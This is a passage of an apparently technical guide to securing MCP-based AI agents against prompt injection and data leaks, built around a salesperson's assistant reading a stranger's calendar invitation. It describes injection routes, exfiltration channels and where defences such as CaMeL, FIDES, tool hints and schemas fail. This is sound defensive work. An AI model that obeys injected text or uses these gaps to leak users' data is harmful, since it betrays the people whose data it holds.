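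Some of those refusals were correct under the policies. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and a planner that allowed any payment specified in the file would have no defence against a forged file. The researchers classify about 20 of the 97 tasks as depending on the content of the data in this way. A better model can reduce the mistakes with placeholders, but it can't determine whether the file can be trusted.

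FIDES also does not prevent some leaks. Suppose a note reveals that a customer is about to cancel, and the assistant checks prices on an outside service in response. The service receives no text from the note, but its operator may infer something from the request. Costa and colleagues chose to allow this because preventing it would mean blocking almost every outside call after the agent had read anything private.

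*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) classifies FIDES as an access-control mechanism. The description fits because FIDES only restricts what the agent may do with a text and does not try to detect whether the text is hostile.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) separates planning from reading even more strictly than FIDES, in which the model chooses its next call after each result. In CaMeL, one model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

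If the salesperson only asks about tomorrow, her program will fetch the events, look up the customers, summarise the notes and show her the result. The program contains no call to `send_email`, so nothing in the invitation can make it send an email. The stranger's text can change the value of a variable or determine which branch runs, but it can't add a new line of code.

Fixing the plan in advance isn't enough if the plan includes sending an email. She might ask the assistant to send the agenda to the contact person in the invitation, and the stranger would supply the address. CaMeL therefore also labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter passes these labels to a policy before each tool call, and the policy allows or denies the call. Somebody has to write these policies, which are small Python functions, for the firm's tools.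 *CaMeLoT* also proposes checking CaMeL's plans with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in its original AgentDojo tests, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later found a more mixed effect on performance. It studied systems in which a central agent delegates work to specialised ones. The study adapted AgentDojo for these systems and tested five models, with 949 attack cases per model and set-up.

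| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Labels kept between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

In all the remaining successes, an agent passed on outside text as part of an instruction to another agent, which treated the whole message as coming from its user. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the text's label was lost between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what the agents can do, protecting each one separately can't guarantee the safety of a team that reads untrusted data. Their version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached.

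On a second benchmark, with 112 professional tasks, ordinary CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Part of the difficulty is that writing a program in advance requires the format of each tool's output, which the researchers had to add to all the tool descriptions.

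For GPT-5.5, the figures show a drawback to CaMeL and no benefit, since no attack succeeded even without it. There is still reason to use it, because the attackers in this test didn't adapt, and CaMeL's fixed plan doesn't depend on how persuasive the injected text is. The tests applied no policies to the data itself, so they show only that attacks couldn't change the plan. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped design CaMeL, so an independent test would be useful.

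FIDES and CaMeL both treat tool descriptions as trusted. In either system, the currency converter's rule about outgoing mail would reach the planning model as trusted configuration, and the resulting call could pass the integrity check. Labelling all descriptions as untrusted would block every consequential action from the start. A host that uses these designs therefore also needs vetted and pinned descriptions.

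### Labels in MCP itself

Whichever planner is used, the calendar server is in the best position to label a calendar entry. SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", proposes a standard way for MCP servers to provide such labels. (An SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is the usual route for changing the protocol.) According to the MCP maintainers, GitHub and OpenAI wrote SEP-1913 together after finding gaps when they ran MCP in production. Existing tool annotations describe what a tool does, and the proposal would also let a server describe the data in a particular result.

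| Proposed field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `sensitiveHint` | Rates sensitivity as low, medium or high | Customer notes: high |
| `privateHint` | Marks private data | Customer notes |
| `openWorldHint` | Marks data from outside a closed system | The stranger's invitation |
| `maliciousActivityHint` | Warns of suspected malicious activity | A message that a scanner has flagged |
| `attribution` | Records where the data came from | Calendar, CRM |

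The labels would accumulate over a session. Sensitivity could rise but never fall, a yes-or-no label would stay on once any result set it, and the list of sources would grow. After reading the invitation and the notes, the salesperson's session would be labeled highly sensitive, private and exposed to outside content. A host could then refuse to pass private data to any tool marked as open-world, which would stop `send_email`.

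That rule is cruder than the one in the worked example. A rating of "high" doesn't identify who may read the notes, so the host can't use it to allow an email to the sales team and block the same email to a stranger. Labels that cover the whole session also bring back the problem that FIDES uses placeholders to avoid. A host could keep each result's labels separate, but it would have to build that itself.

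Servers would still write their own labels, so a dishonest server could mislabel stolen or hostile text. The proposal is more useful for honest servers such as the calendar. Even the maintainers advise against relying on annotations for guarantees. They recommend network controls or a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, if a firm needs to be certain that a tool can't send data out.

Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* of 20 April 2026 still listed the proposal as a draft. The group behind the charter can only make recommendations, and it hasn't settled whether results should have annotations at all. The result labels in the July revision don't include the proposed fields. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, the developer kapil8811 proposed code for a Python library with categories for health, personal and financial data and for credentials.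 The library also covers where data comes from and goes to, and how severe a tool's effects may be.

### When everything becomes untrusted

The main objection to label tracking is that labels spread until they block everything. An office assistant almost always starts by reading a calendar, an inbox or a ticket, and outsiders can write to all of these. If one such item makes the whole session untrusted, the assistant can't send email for the rest of the session. This problem showed up in the FIDES test, where the single-label planner completed only a fifth of the Slack tasks.

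Labelling each item helps a good deal, as FIDES showed outside the travel tasks. It works best when a server returns separate fields, because the planner can then hide the stranger's description and still use the time of the meeting. Some researchers also try to identify which parts of the context influenced an answer. Costa and colleagues describe one method that finds a smaller set of messages that can produce a comparable answer, and gives the new answer only those messages' labels. This could unblock many harmless calls, but the host would still need a safe way to choose the messages.

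The salesperson could also use separate sessions. In the morning, the assistant would brief her for the day in a session with only `list_events` and `get_contact_notes`. Later she would open another with `send_email` and type what she wants to say. The invitation would never be in the same context as the mail tool. This is simple, and a host can enforce it without labeling individual items, but she loses the convenience of having the assistant read the notes and write to the customer in the same session.

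The separation also fails if text moves between the sessions without its label, which could happen through the assistant's saved notes or a file that both sessions can open. The messages between agents in the CaMeL tests are another example. If the salesperson copies a passage herself, she has decided to move it, although she may not have read all of it.

Sometimes the assistant has to do what the labels forbid. For example, the customer may need a delivery date from notes that are restricted to the sales team. Someone with authority then has to make an exception. The host can show the salesperson the recipient and the text, tell her that the text draws on internal notes and an outsider's invitation, and ask whether to send it. Her approval should cover only this text and this recipient. If it made the whole session trusted, the instruction in the outsider's invitation could take effect on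 the next call.

Labels make human approval more practical because the host needs to ask only when a policy would otherwise block the call. If an assistant asked before every action, its user would soon learn to click "always allow", as the researchers feared in the GitHub case. But if nearly every session is untrusted, nearly every email will still need approval, so the quality of the labels affects how often she has to decide. "Protecting tools that write or send" covers what she should see when she does.

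A host could instead raise a document's label automatically when a classifier finds no injection in it. Costa and colleagues mention this option and warn that it can weaken the guarantees. A stranger whose injection gets past the classifier would then have trusted status for everything that follows, which is worse than leaving the label unchanged. For a call that can leak customer data, having a person release a single item is safer.

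### Where the NSA draws the line

In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA tells organisations to define trust boundaries between agents, plugins, models and users, and to place them in separate zones with their own controls, but it doesn't describe this kind of label tracking. It suggests matching the zones to classes of data. For example, an organisation can group tools for public data, such as weather reports, and keep tools for health or financial records in a separate group with controlled access. For private data, the NSA prefers a local copy of the MCP server.

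At the salesperson's firm, this would resemble separate sessions with different tools. It would work well for health records and weather, which rarely belong in the same task. The calendar is harder to place because a single result contains both the firm's private appointments and a stranger's text, which zones for whole tools can't separate.

The guidance also sets a boundary between the calls in a chain. An organisation should treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if it has vetted the tool, and should avoid or restrict forwarding parameters whose source is unclear. In the salesperson's case, this would put a check between the calendar's result and the arguments of `send_email`, where the stranger's attack crosses from one server to another. But the checks the NSA recommends are mainly length limits, searches for forbidden keywords, detection of injected prompts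 and application-specific rules. An ordinary sentence with a false claim would pass most of these.

The NSA recommends protecting the edge of the network with a filtering proxy, which allows outgoing connections only to approved addresses, or with software that checks outgoing traffic for sensitive data. A proxy can stop a compromised tool from contacting an unknown server, whatever the model has read. It would probably not stop the salesperson's assistant from mailing the notes, because the connection goes to the firm's own mail service, which the proxy has to allow. The stranger's address appears only inside the message, so the mail tool has to check the recipient.

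## Sorting tools into read, write and execute

A mail tool can check the recipient of every message. That check does not help with `list_events`, which has no recipient, or with `run_command`, which can send data out without going through a mail tool. The salesperson's host must therefore identify the kind of tool before choosing a safeguard.

One way to sort tools is by the worst effect a single call can have, whatever arguments the model fills in:

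| Category | What a call can do at worst | The salesperson's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Return data without changing anything | `list_events`, `get_contact_notes` |
| Write | Change data or send a message, through an operation the developer fixed in advance | `send_email` |
| Execute | Run code or commands that the model chooses at the time of the call | `run_command` |

An injected instruction can make `send_email` send the wrong text to the wrong person, but the tool can still only send email. The server's developer knows each of the tool's arguments and can write a check for it. Nobody can list everything `run_command` could do, which is the main reason to separate execute tools from write tools.

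A tool's worst effect matters more than its usual one because an attacker may choose the arguments. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the same test in *When Neither Side Confirms*, a study of how hosts and servers ask for approval. They count a tool as destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This one class covers all execute tools and most write tools.

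Read, write and execute are analysts' categories. MCP itself has only one kind of tool, and a client calls every tool with the same `tools/call` message. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) instead sorts 177,000 MCP tools into perception, reasoning and action, which suits its question of whether agents observe the digital economy or change it. Human reviewers agreed with the study's automated sorting for 81% of the tools they checked, so even a coarse division leaves a fair number of doubtful cases.

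### The four hints

MCP describes a tool's behaviour in its own terms, using four optional yes-or-no annotations that the maintainers added in March 2025. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to them in the July revision.

| Hint | Meaning when true | If absent | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation dialog |
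| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; when false, it only adds things | True | Show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

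The hints about destructive and repeated calls apply only if the tool isn't read-only. The defaults describe the worst case, so a client should treat a currency converter without annotations as a tool that may destroy data and contact anyone.

`idempotentHint` indicates whether a tool call is safe to retry, which a host may need to know even when no attacker is involved. If an assistant pays an invoice but the confirmation gets lost, trying again may make the firm pay twice. When a retry isn't safe, the host can't find out from the hints whether the first payment went through. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, list eight such failures, including duplicate payments and refunds for payments that never happened. They conclude that the hints can't fully express any of the capabilities a host would need to rule these failures out.

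The hints don't match the three categories exactly either. An honest developer could label the salesperson's tools as follows, with a file-deletion tool added for comparison.

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open-world | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_events` | True | – | – | Debatable | Read |
| `send_email` | False | False | False | True | Write |
| `delete_file`, on her laptop | False | True | True | False | Write |
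| `run_command` | False | True | False | True | Execute |

Sending an email adds a message and overwrites nothing, so a tool's developer can honestly call `send_email` non-destructive, even though nobody can take the message back. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, the developer gyorgy suggests using the hints to sort tools into read-only, recoverable and destructive ones. Under that scheme, `send_email` would count as recoverable even when it sends customer notes to a stranger.

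`run_command` has the same hint values that a client assumes for a tool with no annotations, so a host can't recognise an execute tool from the hints alone. The value of `openWorldHint` for the calendar depends on what the developer considers external. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol note that "external" can mean anything beyond the firm's network or anything beyond the local machine. A developer who considers the calendar internal would mark it as closed, and a host relying on that label would have no reason to inspect the stranger's invitation.

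### Private data and ways out

None of the hints indicates whether a tool returns private data. A contributor to the project, olaservo (2026), added hints to all 18 tools of Everything, an example server that developers can use as a model for their own. One of the tools returns all the machine's environment variables, where many programs keep their passwords and access keys. Its hints accurately describe it as read-only, non-destructive and closed-world, but a host that runs such tools without asking the user would put the keys into the model's context.

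The hints don't separate tools that can send data out from tools that only bring it in. A web search and `send_email` are both open-world, but the search mainly brings in strangers' text, while `send_email` can send them private text. A host needs to distinguish the two to stop the lethal trifecta. The maintainers quote a reader of Willison's newsletter who proposed a separate label for each of the trifecta's three capabilities, so that a host could refuse to combine them in one tainted chain of calls. SEP-1913 would fill part of this gap by marking the data in results.

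A firm that runs both the host and the servers can add its own labels without waiting for a new standard. It can put them in `_meta`, a field that MCP reserves for extra information, and program its host to read them. Hosts made by others will ignore labels they aren't programmed to read.

### What use is a label that may be false?

When developers first discussed the annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the display title.

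As a compromise, the maintainers called every annotation a hint, required clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and let each client decide how much weight to give them. The Model Context Protocol schema is closer to Hosmer's position, since it includes the rule that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

Hosmer's rule is right for any label that makes a host less careful. If a malicious server marks a deletion tool as read-only and the host skips its dialog, the files are gone. A label that makes the host more careful is different. A server that falsely calls its tool destructive gains nothing except an extra question to the user, so the host can believe the warning at little cost. (A server could produce warnings in bulk to tire the user out, but leaving all its tools unlabelled would have the same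 effect in a host that follows the defaults.)

The title seems riskier than the maintainers now consider it. They call it harmless even from an untrusted server, since the worst result is a bad display name. But if an approval dialog shows the title "Convert currency" for a tool that uploads files, the user may unknowingly approve an upload. Unlike the other four standard annotations, which are yes-or-no values, the title holds free text, so it can also carry an instruction to the model.

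### Hints and contracts

The maintainers distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. They argue that if a label is useful only when it is true, the property it describes should be enforced in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime environment.

Suppose the calendar server marks all its tools as read-only. This label is a hint. If the salesperson's firm also gives the server a token that permits only reading, the calendar service will reject any attempt to change an appointment. The token works as a contract that holds even if an attacker takes over the server. With such a token, the firm risks little by trusting the hint, because a false label could cause a confirmation dialog to be skipped but could not let the server change an appointment.

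Without a contract, a firm can still base policy on a hint if someone other than the server's author has reason to believe it. The clearest case is a firm's own server behind its own login, where those who write the hints are accountable to those who rely on them. Reviewing an outside server's code also works if the firm runs the version it reviewed, which it can't ensure for a remote server.

A vetted registry reviews tools on behalf of many firms. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* promotes policies built on verified tool metadata, which the company sells. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) gives similar advice without promoting a product. Before a client shows a tool to a model, it should compare the metadata with the code, consult a list of allowed tools or check whether someone has verified the tool. If the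 tool later departs from what it declared, the client should disable it or give it lower priority. A registry's reliability depends on its checks, though, and it has to repeat them for every new version of a tool.

In practice, most clients make none of these distinctions. According to the maintainers, these clients treat installing a server as the sign that the user trusts it.

### What hosts do with the hints

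Many tools have no annotations. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found none on 58.8% of the 2,766 tools on 195 working servers from the official registry. Of the 194 servers that offered tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. A missing annotation therefore reflects the server author's habits and gives no information about the particular tool. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools in a sample of open-source servers.

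The maintainers describe confirmation prompts as the most common use of annotations, but few hosts seem to base their prompts on them. Yao and colleagues traced the default path of an ordinary tool call in the source code of 41 open-source hosts and development kits:

- Thirty-two had no approval step at all.
- Seven asked before ordinary calls. One of them, the code editor VS Code, skips the question for tools marked as read-only.
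- Qwen Code left the decision to a classifier.
- Only Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding assistant, decided from the annotations. It asks unless a tool is marked as read-only and not destructive, or as non-destructive and closed-world.

Codex CLI's rule handles `send_email` well. The tool is non-destructive but open-world, so Codex CLI prompts the user for approval. A host that checked only `destructiveHint` would send the notes without asking.

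Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every host asked for approval before using any tool not marked as read-only or non-destructive. They paired 269 destructive tools with each host. Under current defaults, 60.7% of the pairs involving finished applications had no approval step. The new rule would reduce this to 5.4%. Including destructive tools that their automatic search had missed raises the figure to at least 10.6% for all 41 hosts.

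The drawback is that users would have to answer many more prompts. For tools that had looked destructive in the search but turned out to be harmless, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

The calculation assumes that servers are honest and has hosts trust every server's labels, which the specification forbids. The 5.4% are destructive tools labelled as safe. Some of those labels may be correct by MCP's definition, because Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, while MCP counts additions as non-destructive. The result is therefore good evidence that cautious defaults would close most of the gap left by honest but careless developers, but it doesn't measure how well the rule would work against servers that deliberately mislabel their tools.

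In March 2026 the maintainers knew of no client that let users filter tools by annotation or showed the annotations in its approval prompts. The closest thing in production was the read-only mode of GitHub's MCP server, which about 17% of users had switched on. In that mode the agent can read repositories but can't change them. This would have blocked the public post at the end of Invariant Labs' GitHub attack, but it wouldn't stop an agent from reading the private repository and sending the contents out through a different server's tool.

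The maintainers attribute the uneven adoption to a split among users. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as an obstacle and prefer to confine the agent in a sandbox, while large firms want more annotations than MCP offers.

### Tools that are hard to place

A tool that fetches web pages can leak data even though its developer can mark it as read-only because it changes nothing on the salesperson's laptop. The model chooses the address, which can contain a customer's phone number, and whoever runs the site can read that number in the server's log. ForcedLeak passed data out in a similar way, in a request for an image. The documentation for MCP's C# library, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, defines read-only tools more strictly, as tools that create, update or delete no data in any system. Read literally, this would exclude the fetch tool, because every request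 creates a log entry somewhere.

It is more useful to keep the fetch tool among the read tools and record separately that it allows egress. Every tool on a remote server passes its arguments to the server's operator, so if sending data out made something a write tool, `get_contact_notes` would become one as soon as an outside company hosted the CRM. A host should record egress separately for every tool, because the category covers only what a call can change.

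A database tool that accepts any query is an execute tool, even if people use it only to look things up. The Model Context Protocol page on tools gives an example, `execute_sql`, whose `query` argument is a free string. A SQL query can retrieve a customer's record or delete the whole table. How dangerous the tool is depends on the database account it uses, so its name and schema aren't enough to classify it. If the account can only read, and the database offers no functions that reach outside it, the worst a call can do is return data, and the tool belongs with the read tools. It may still return every record in the database, so it needs narrower rights than the label "read" suggests.

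Writing a configuration file can have effects after the tool call ends. Suppose the assistant has a `create_file` tool that adds new files to the laptop and never overwrites old ones. The developer can honestly mark it as non-destructive and closed-world, and under Codex CLI's rule it would then run without a prompt. But most computers have a folder whose programs start when the user logs in. If an injected instruction makes the assistant put a script there, the laptop will run it at the next login, with no further tool call for a host to inspect.

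The worst effect of a call must include such delayed effects, so `create_file` is an execute tool. It becomes a write tool if something reliably stops it from writing anywhere that programs load code or settings from. The same tool can therefore belong to different categories on two computers, and the server's developer, who writes the hints, cannot know which applies.

The last difficult kind is a tool with several functions. `manage_files` might list files or delete them, depending on an argument called `action`. If it is classified by its most harmful call, it is a destructive write tool, so a careful host will ask the salesperson for permission every time the assistant lists a folder. These repeated requests encourage her to click "always allow", which would also allow deletions. The simplest remedy, which gyorgy recommends, is to offer one tool for each action. Each tool can then have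 labels that are accurate for every call, and the firm can leave out the deletion tool.

### Labels for a single call

*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposes another remedy that would let developers avoid splitting tools like `manage_files`. Before calling a tool, the client would send the server a new `tools/resolve` request with the tool's name and intended arguments. The server would reply with a full tool definition whose labels fit those arguments. For `manage_files` with the action "read", the reply would mark the tool as read-only and non-destructive, and the host could proceed without a dialog. For a deletion, the host would keep the warning.

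The step is optional. The ordinary labels still describe the worst case, so a client that never sends the new request loses only convenience. Morrow would like to use the same exchange for permissions later. GitHub's server currently has to request access to private repositories even if the user only wants to work on public ones, because the same tool handles both. If the server could specify the permissions each call requires, the agent might never receive the wider permission.

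Reviewers have mostly raised practical objections. The developer connor4312 liked the idea but asked what a client should do if the reply contains a different input schema, which could invalidate the arguments the client had just sent. He also suggested letting developers offer the feature for individual tools. gyorgy raised a more fundamental objection, that a server that gives false information in its tool list can do so just as easily in reply to `tools/resolve`. This objection also applies to SEP-1913.

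`tools/resolve` could also expose data to servers the user doesn't fully trust. Clients should show the user a call's arguments before sending them, but `tools/resolve` would send them to the server to determine whether the user needs to be asked. If the arguments contained customer notes, the server would receive the notes before the user could object. A host could avoid this by using `tools/resolve` only with servers that are already allowed to see the data.

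The method also suits some tools much better than others. A server can easily check whether `action` is "read" or "delete", but it is far harder to predict what an arbitrary shell command will do, since the command may start a program the server has no information about. To be safe, a server would have to return its worst-case labels for execute tools nearly every time.

SEP-1862 moved from proposal to draft in February 2026, when a maintainer became its sponsor. The April charter of the group that discusses annotations still listed it as a draft, and the July revision doesn't include it. The Model Context Protocol index of proposals, whose newest entry dates from 5 October 2026, doesn't list it as accepted or final.

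## Protecting tools that read

`list_events` and `get_contact_notes` change nothing, but reading data carries two risks. It can bring hostile text into the model's context, as the calendar did with the stranger's invitation. It can also bring in secrets that the model's later actions might reveal. Customer notes are harmless on the salesperson's screen, but a model that reads them and can also send mail may leak them.

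A safeguard against one danger may do nothing about the other. Letting the assistant look up fewer customers reduces what it can leak, but it still reads the instruction in the invitation. The host can remove that instruction by hiding the invitation's description, but the notes remain exposed to the next hostile text.

### Reading without asking

Hosts often run read tools without asking the user, because a read leaves nothing to undo and an assistant may need dozens of reads to answer one question. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so asking before every read could make more important approval requests less effective.

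A dialog wouldn't have stopped the invitation anyway, because before `list_events` runs, the host can show the salesperson only the request, which is just tomorrow's date. She can't judge the stranger's text until the server has returned it.

A host can reasonably approve a read tool automatically if the tool really can't change anything, its arguments go only to a system allowed to see them, and the host checks any later action before it runs. `list_events` qualifies if the firm runs its own calendar and the host checks outgoing mail. `get_contact_notes` needs more care because hostile text can influence whose notes the assistant fetches.

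### Credentials for fewer records

If `get_contact_notes` uses an account that can open every record in the CRM, an injected instruction can make the model request any of them. With a read-only token limited to the salesperson's own 60 customers, the CRM refuses requests for other records, whatever the model has read. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) notes that MCP tools often have more authority than they need, and advises limiting an agent's database access to the records it requires. Limiting access also helps when there is no attacker, since an agent may expose secrets while trying to fix a fault.

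Limiting the token's access adds some administration and makes the assistant less flexible. When the salesperson covers for a sick colleague, her assistant can't open his customers' notes until someone extends the token. The limit also works only if the server enforces it. Errico and colleagues mention a bug in the MCP server of Asana, a maker of project management software, that exposed data across customer accounts.

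Even a perfect token leaves her own 60 customers exposed. It also doesn't keep the invitation out, since she is allowed to read the calendar it is in.

### Returning fewer fields

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes an agent that needs only an email address but calls a contact tool that also returns a phone number, a postal address, a description and comments. The extra fields give an attacker more places to put an instruction and more data to steal. A server can avoid this by offering a narrower tool. For an assistant that books appointments, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a calendar interface that finds free times without giving the agent any event descriptions.

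Few servers seem to limit their output for security reasons. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, audited 177 tools from 20 widely used MCP servers. Their software flagged 143 as possible routes for injection. The researchers then read the source code of those 143 and found that 132 (92.3%) returned outside content unfiltered, five filtered it partially, and six had an effective defence, such as a pattern filter or deliberately reduced output.

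Other tools were safer by accident. The source code wholly or partly ruled out the predicted attack in 38 cases, and in 24 of these the tool reduced outside content to identifiers, counts or status codes. But selecting fields helps only if the remaining ones can't hold an instruction. When the researchers ran the 143 tools, 88 reformatted outside content or selected fields from it but still returned content that could hold an instruction, and another 16 returned outside content word for word. For example, the title of a GitHub pull request can carry an instruction from another user, even though it looks like a minor detail.

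The audit also found a write tool with the same problem. When an assistant renames a user group in Slack, the tool's reply can include the group's existing description, which someone else may have written. A host should therefore apply these safeguards to the results of every tool, including `send_email`.

Field selection requires a developer to predict what users will ask. Yu and colleagues let the model choose which data to keep from each call. Before calling a tool, the model specifies the data it expects, its format and any limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. After the call, a separate request to the model extracts only that data. Extraction can't clean a long text that the task needs in full, so they added a check that shows the text to the model and looks for an attempted tool call. If the text triggers one, the model removes the words responsible.

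The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b on AgentDojo, under the strongest of the three attacks they tried.

| Protection | Attack success rate | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 61.9% |
| Only the data needed | 4.5% | 54.6% |
| Only the data needed, plus the check on long text | 0.5% | 48.5% |

Task completion can fall further. With qwen3-32b, the two measures together cut the attack success rate from 29.8% to 0.1%, but they also cut task completion without an attack from 83.5% to 45.4%. All three attacks used fixed wording, and the model that extracts the data has to read the hostile text. An attacker who adapted to this extraction step, as in *The Attacker Moves Second*, would probably succeed more than 0.5% of the time.

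### Typed values

Ordinary code can do some of this checking without a model. If a field may hold only a date, the host can reject any value that doesn't parse as one. MCP supports such checks through output schemas, in which a server declares the structure of a tool's results. According to the Model Context Protocol page on tools, a server that provides a schema must follow it, and clients should validate results against it. But *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* found output schemas on only 234 of 1,856 tools (12.6%).

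A result can pass validation and still be unsafe. In an example on the protocol's page, a weather tool returns the temperature and humidity as numbers and the conditions as a string. An instruction to forward the user's mail is also a string, so it would pass validation in the conditions field. The developer could prevent this by allowing only fixed values such as "sunny" and "cloudy".

Requiring a value to match a pattern protects less than restricting it to a fixed list. For example, the part of an email address before the @ sign can have up to 64 characters, so a valid address can contain a short command with hyphens between the words. The following checks are stricter, but they can't establish that a value is true.

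| Field | Weak check | Strict check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a meeting | It is a string | Code can parse it as a date and time | The time is false |
| Customer | It is a string | The number exists in the CRM | It is the wrong customer |
| Sales stage | It is a string | It is one of five fixed stages | It is the wrong stage |
| Email address | It contains an @ sign | It matches an address the firm has verified | The address is out of date |
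| Description | It is a string | None, if the model needs the full text | It contains an instruction |

Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their example, the user asks an agent to send a payment to a doctor, and the attacker has planted a false address for the doctor. The address has the right format and the payment is what the user asked for, so their defence lets it through.

The host must also give the model the same data that it validated. MCP advises servers to repeat structured results as plain text for older clients. If the host validates the structured version but gives the model the text, the validation doesn't protect the model. JSON Schema, the language of these schemas, by default allows fields that the schema doesn't mention. The version that MCP uses by default also doesn't check formats such as "date" unless the developer turns checking on.

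Error messages can also bypass the schema because they reach the model as plain text. The host can replace them with fixed messages, but the model then loses details that might help it correct the request.

### Labels for author and source

Strict types would also remove text the salesperson wrote herself. If each item is labeled with its author and source, the host can give the model her own calendar entries in full and withhold only the outsiders' descriptions. Zhang and colleagues recommend that servers preserve this information and keep outside content separate from text the server generates. They suspect that developers now treat any valid reply from a service as safe, when they should distinguish between the service and the people who write in it.

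The label that identifies the author must be a typed value, such as an account number or a fixed category like "outside the firm". If the server uses a display name, a stranger can put an instruction in that name.

Labels take the server's developers some work to add, and when a colleague saves a note containing text pasted from a customer, the label still attributes that text to the colleague. The host's code also has to act on the labels, for instance through the label rules described earlier.

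### A reader without tools

Sometimes a model needs information from text that the host would otherwise withhold. For example, it has to read a customer's notes to find out whether the customer has complained. FIDES leaves such reading to a separate model without tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the general design, Willison's dual LLM pattern. A quarantined model reads the text, a privileged model has the tools but never receives the text, and ordinary code passes answers from one to the other. In the strictest version, that code accepts only constrained answers, such as a number or an item from a fixed list.

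The design assumes that an attacker may take full control of the quarantined model, but the attacker can then only choose among the permitted answers. If the host gives each document to a separate copy of the model, a hostile document can falsify only the answer about itself. In a search for invoices, for example, a malicious file could make the model classify it as an invoice, but it couldn't affect how the other files were classified.

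Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for the pattern through case studies but do not measure how well it works. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built three agents on this principle and compared them with unprotected versions. The quarantined model could send the acting model only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. The researchers also capped the length of lists, since a long list of numbers could encode a message.

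| Agent | Model | Attack success, unprotected → protected | Tasks completed without an attack, unprotected → protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Arranging meetings | GPT-4o | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | GPT-5.2 | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The meetings agent is the closest to the salesperson's assistant. It arranged meeting times by email and could read the user's private calendar. The unprotected version read the emails and the calendar together, and a malicious correspondent got it to reveal private event details in 63 of 100 email threads. In the protected version, the quarantined model read the emails and returned a list of proposed times, each from a fixed set of slots. The acting model needed nothing else from the emails to find a time that suited both people, so the protection did little to hinder the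 task.

The bug-fixing agent needed far more from the text. Its quarantined model could return the type of bug, chosen from about 50 categories, and the files and lines where the fault might be. It couldn't pass on the reporter's explanation, and the agent fixed about a third fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues also had to do considerable testing to find a suitable set of answers.

The tests used one fixed attack per agent, so the zeros would be weak evidence on their own. The stronger evidence is the design, because the permitted values leave no room for a new instruction, however the attacker words the text. But he can still make the quarantined model return false values. A hostile bug report could send the agent to the wrong file, and a hostile review could give itself a perfect score. (The shopping agent used the median score so that a single review would have little influence.)

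Free text can also cause harm later if the acting model passes it on unread. The protected meetings agent copies a description from the emails into the new calendar entry without reading it. This is safe during that task, but another assistant could read the full description in the user's calendar the next day.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly warn that a quarantined model drafting a reply from both a hostile email and private data can hide the data in invisible characters. The model should therefore receive the hostile text without any private data, which rules out some useful replies.

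### The invitation and the notes after filtering

With these safeguards in place, the acting model would receive much less of the stranger's invitation.

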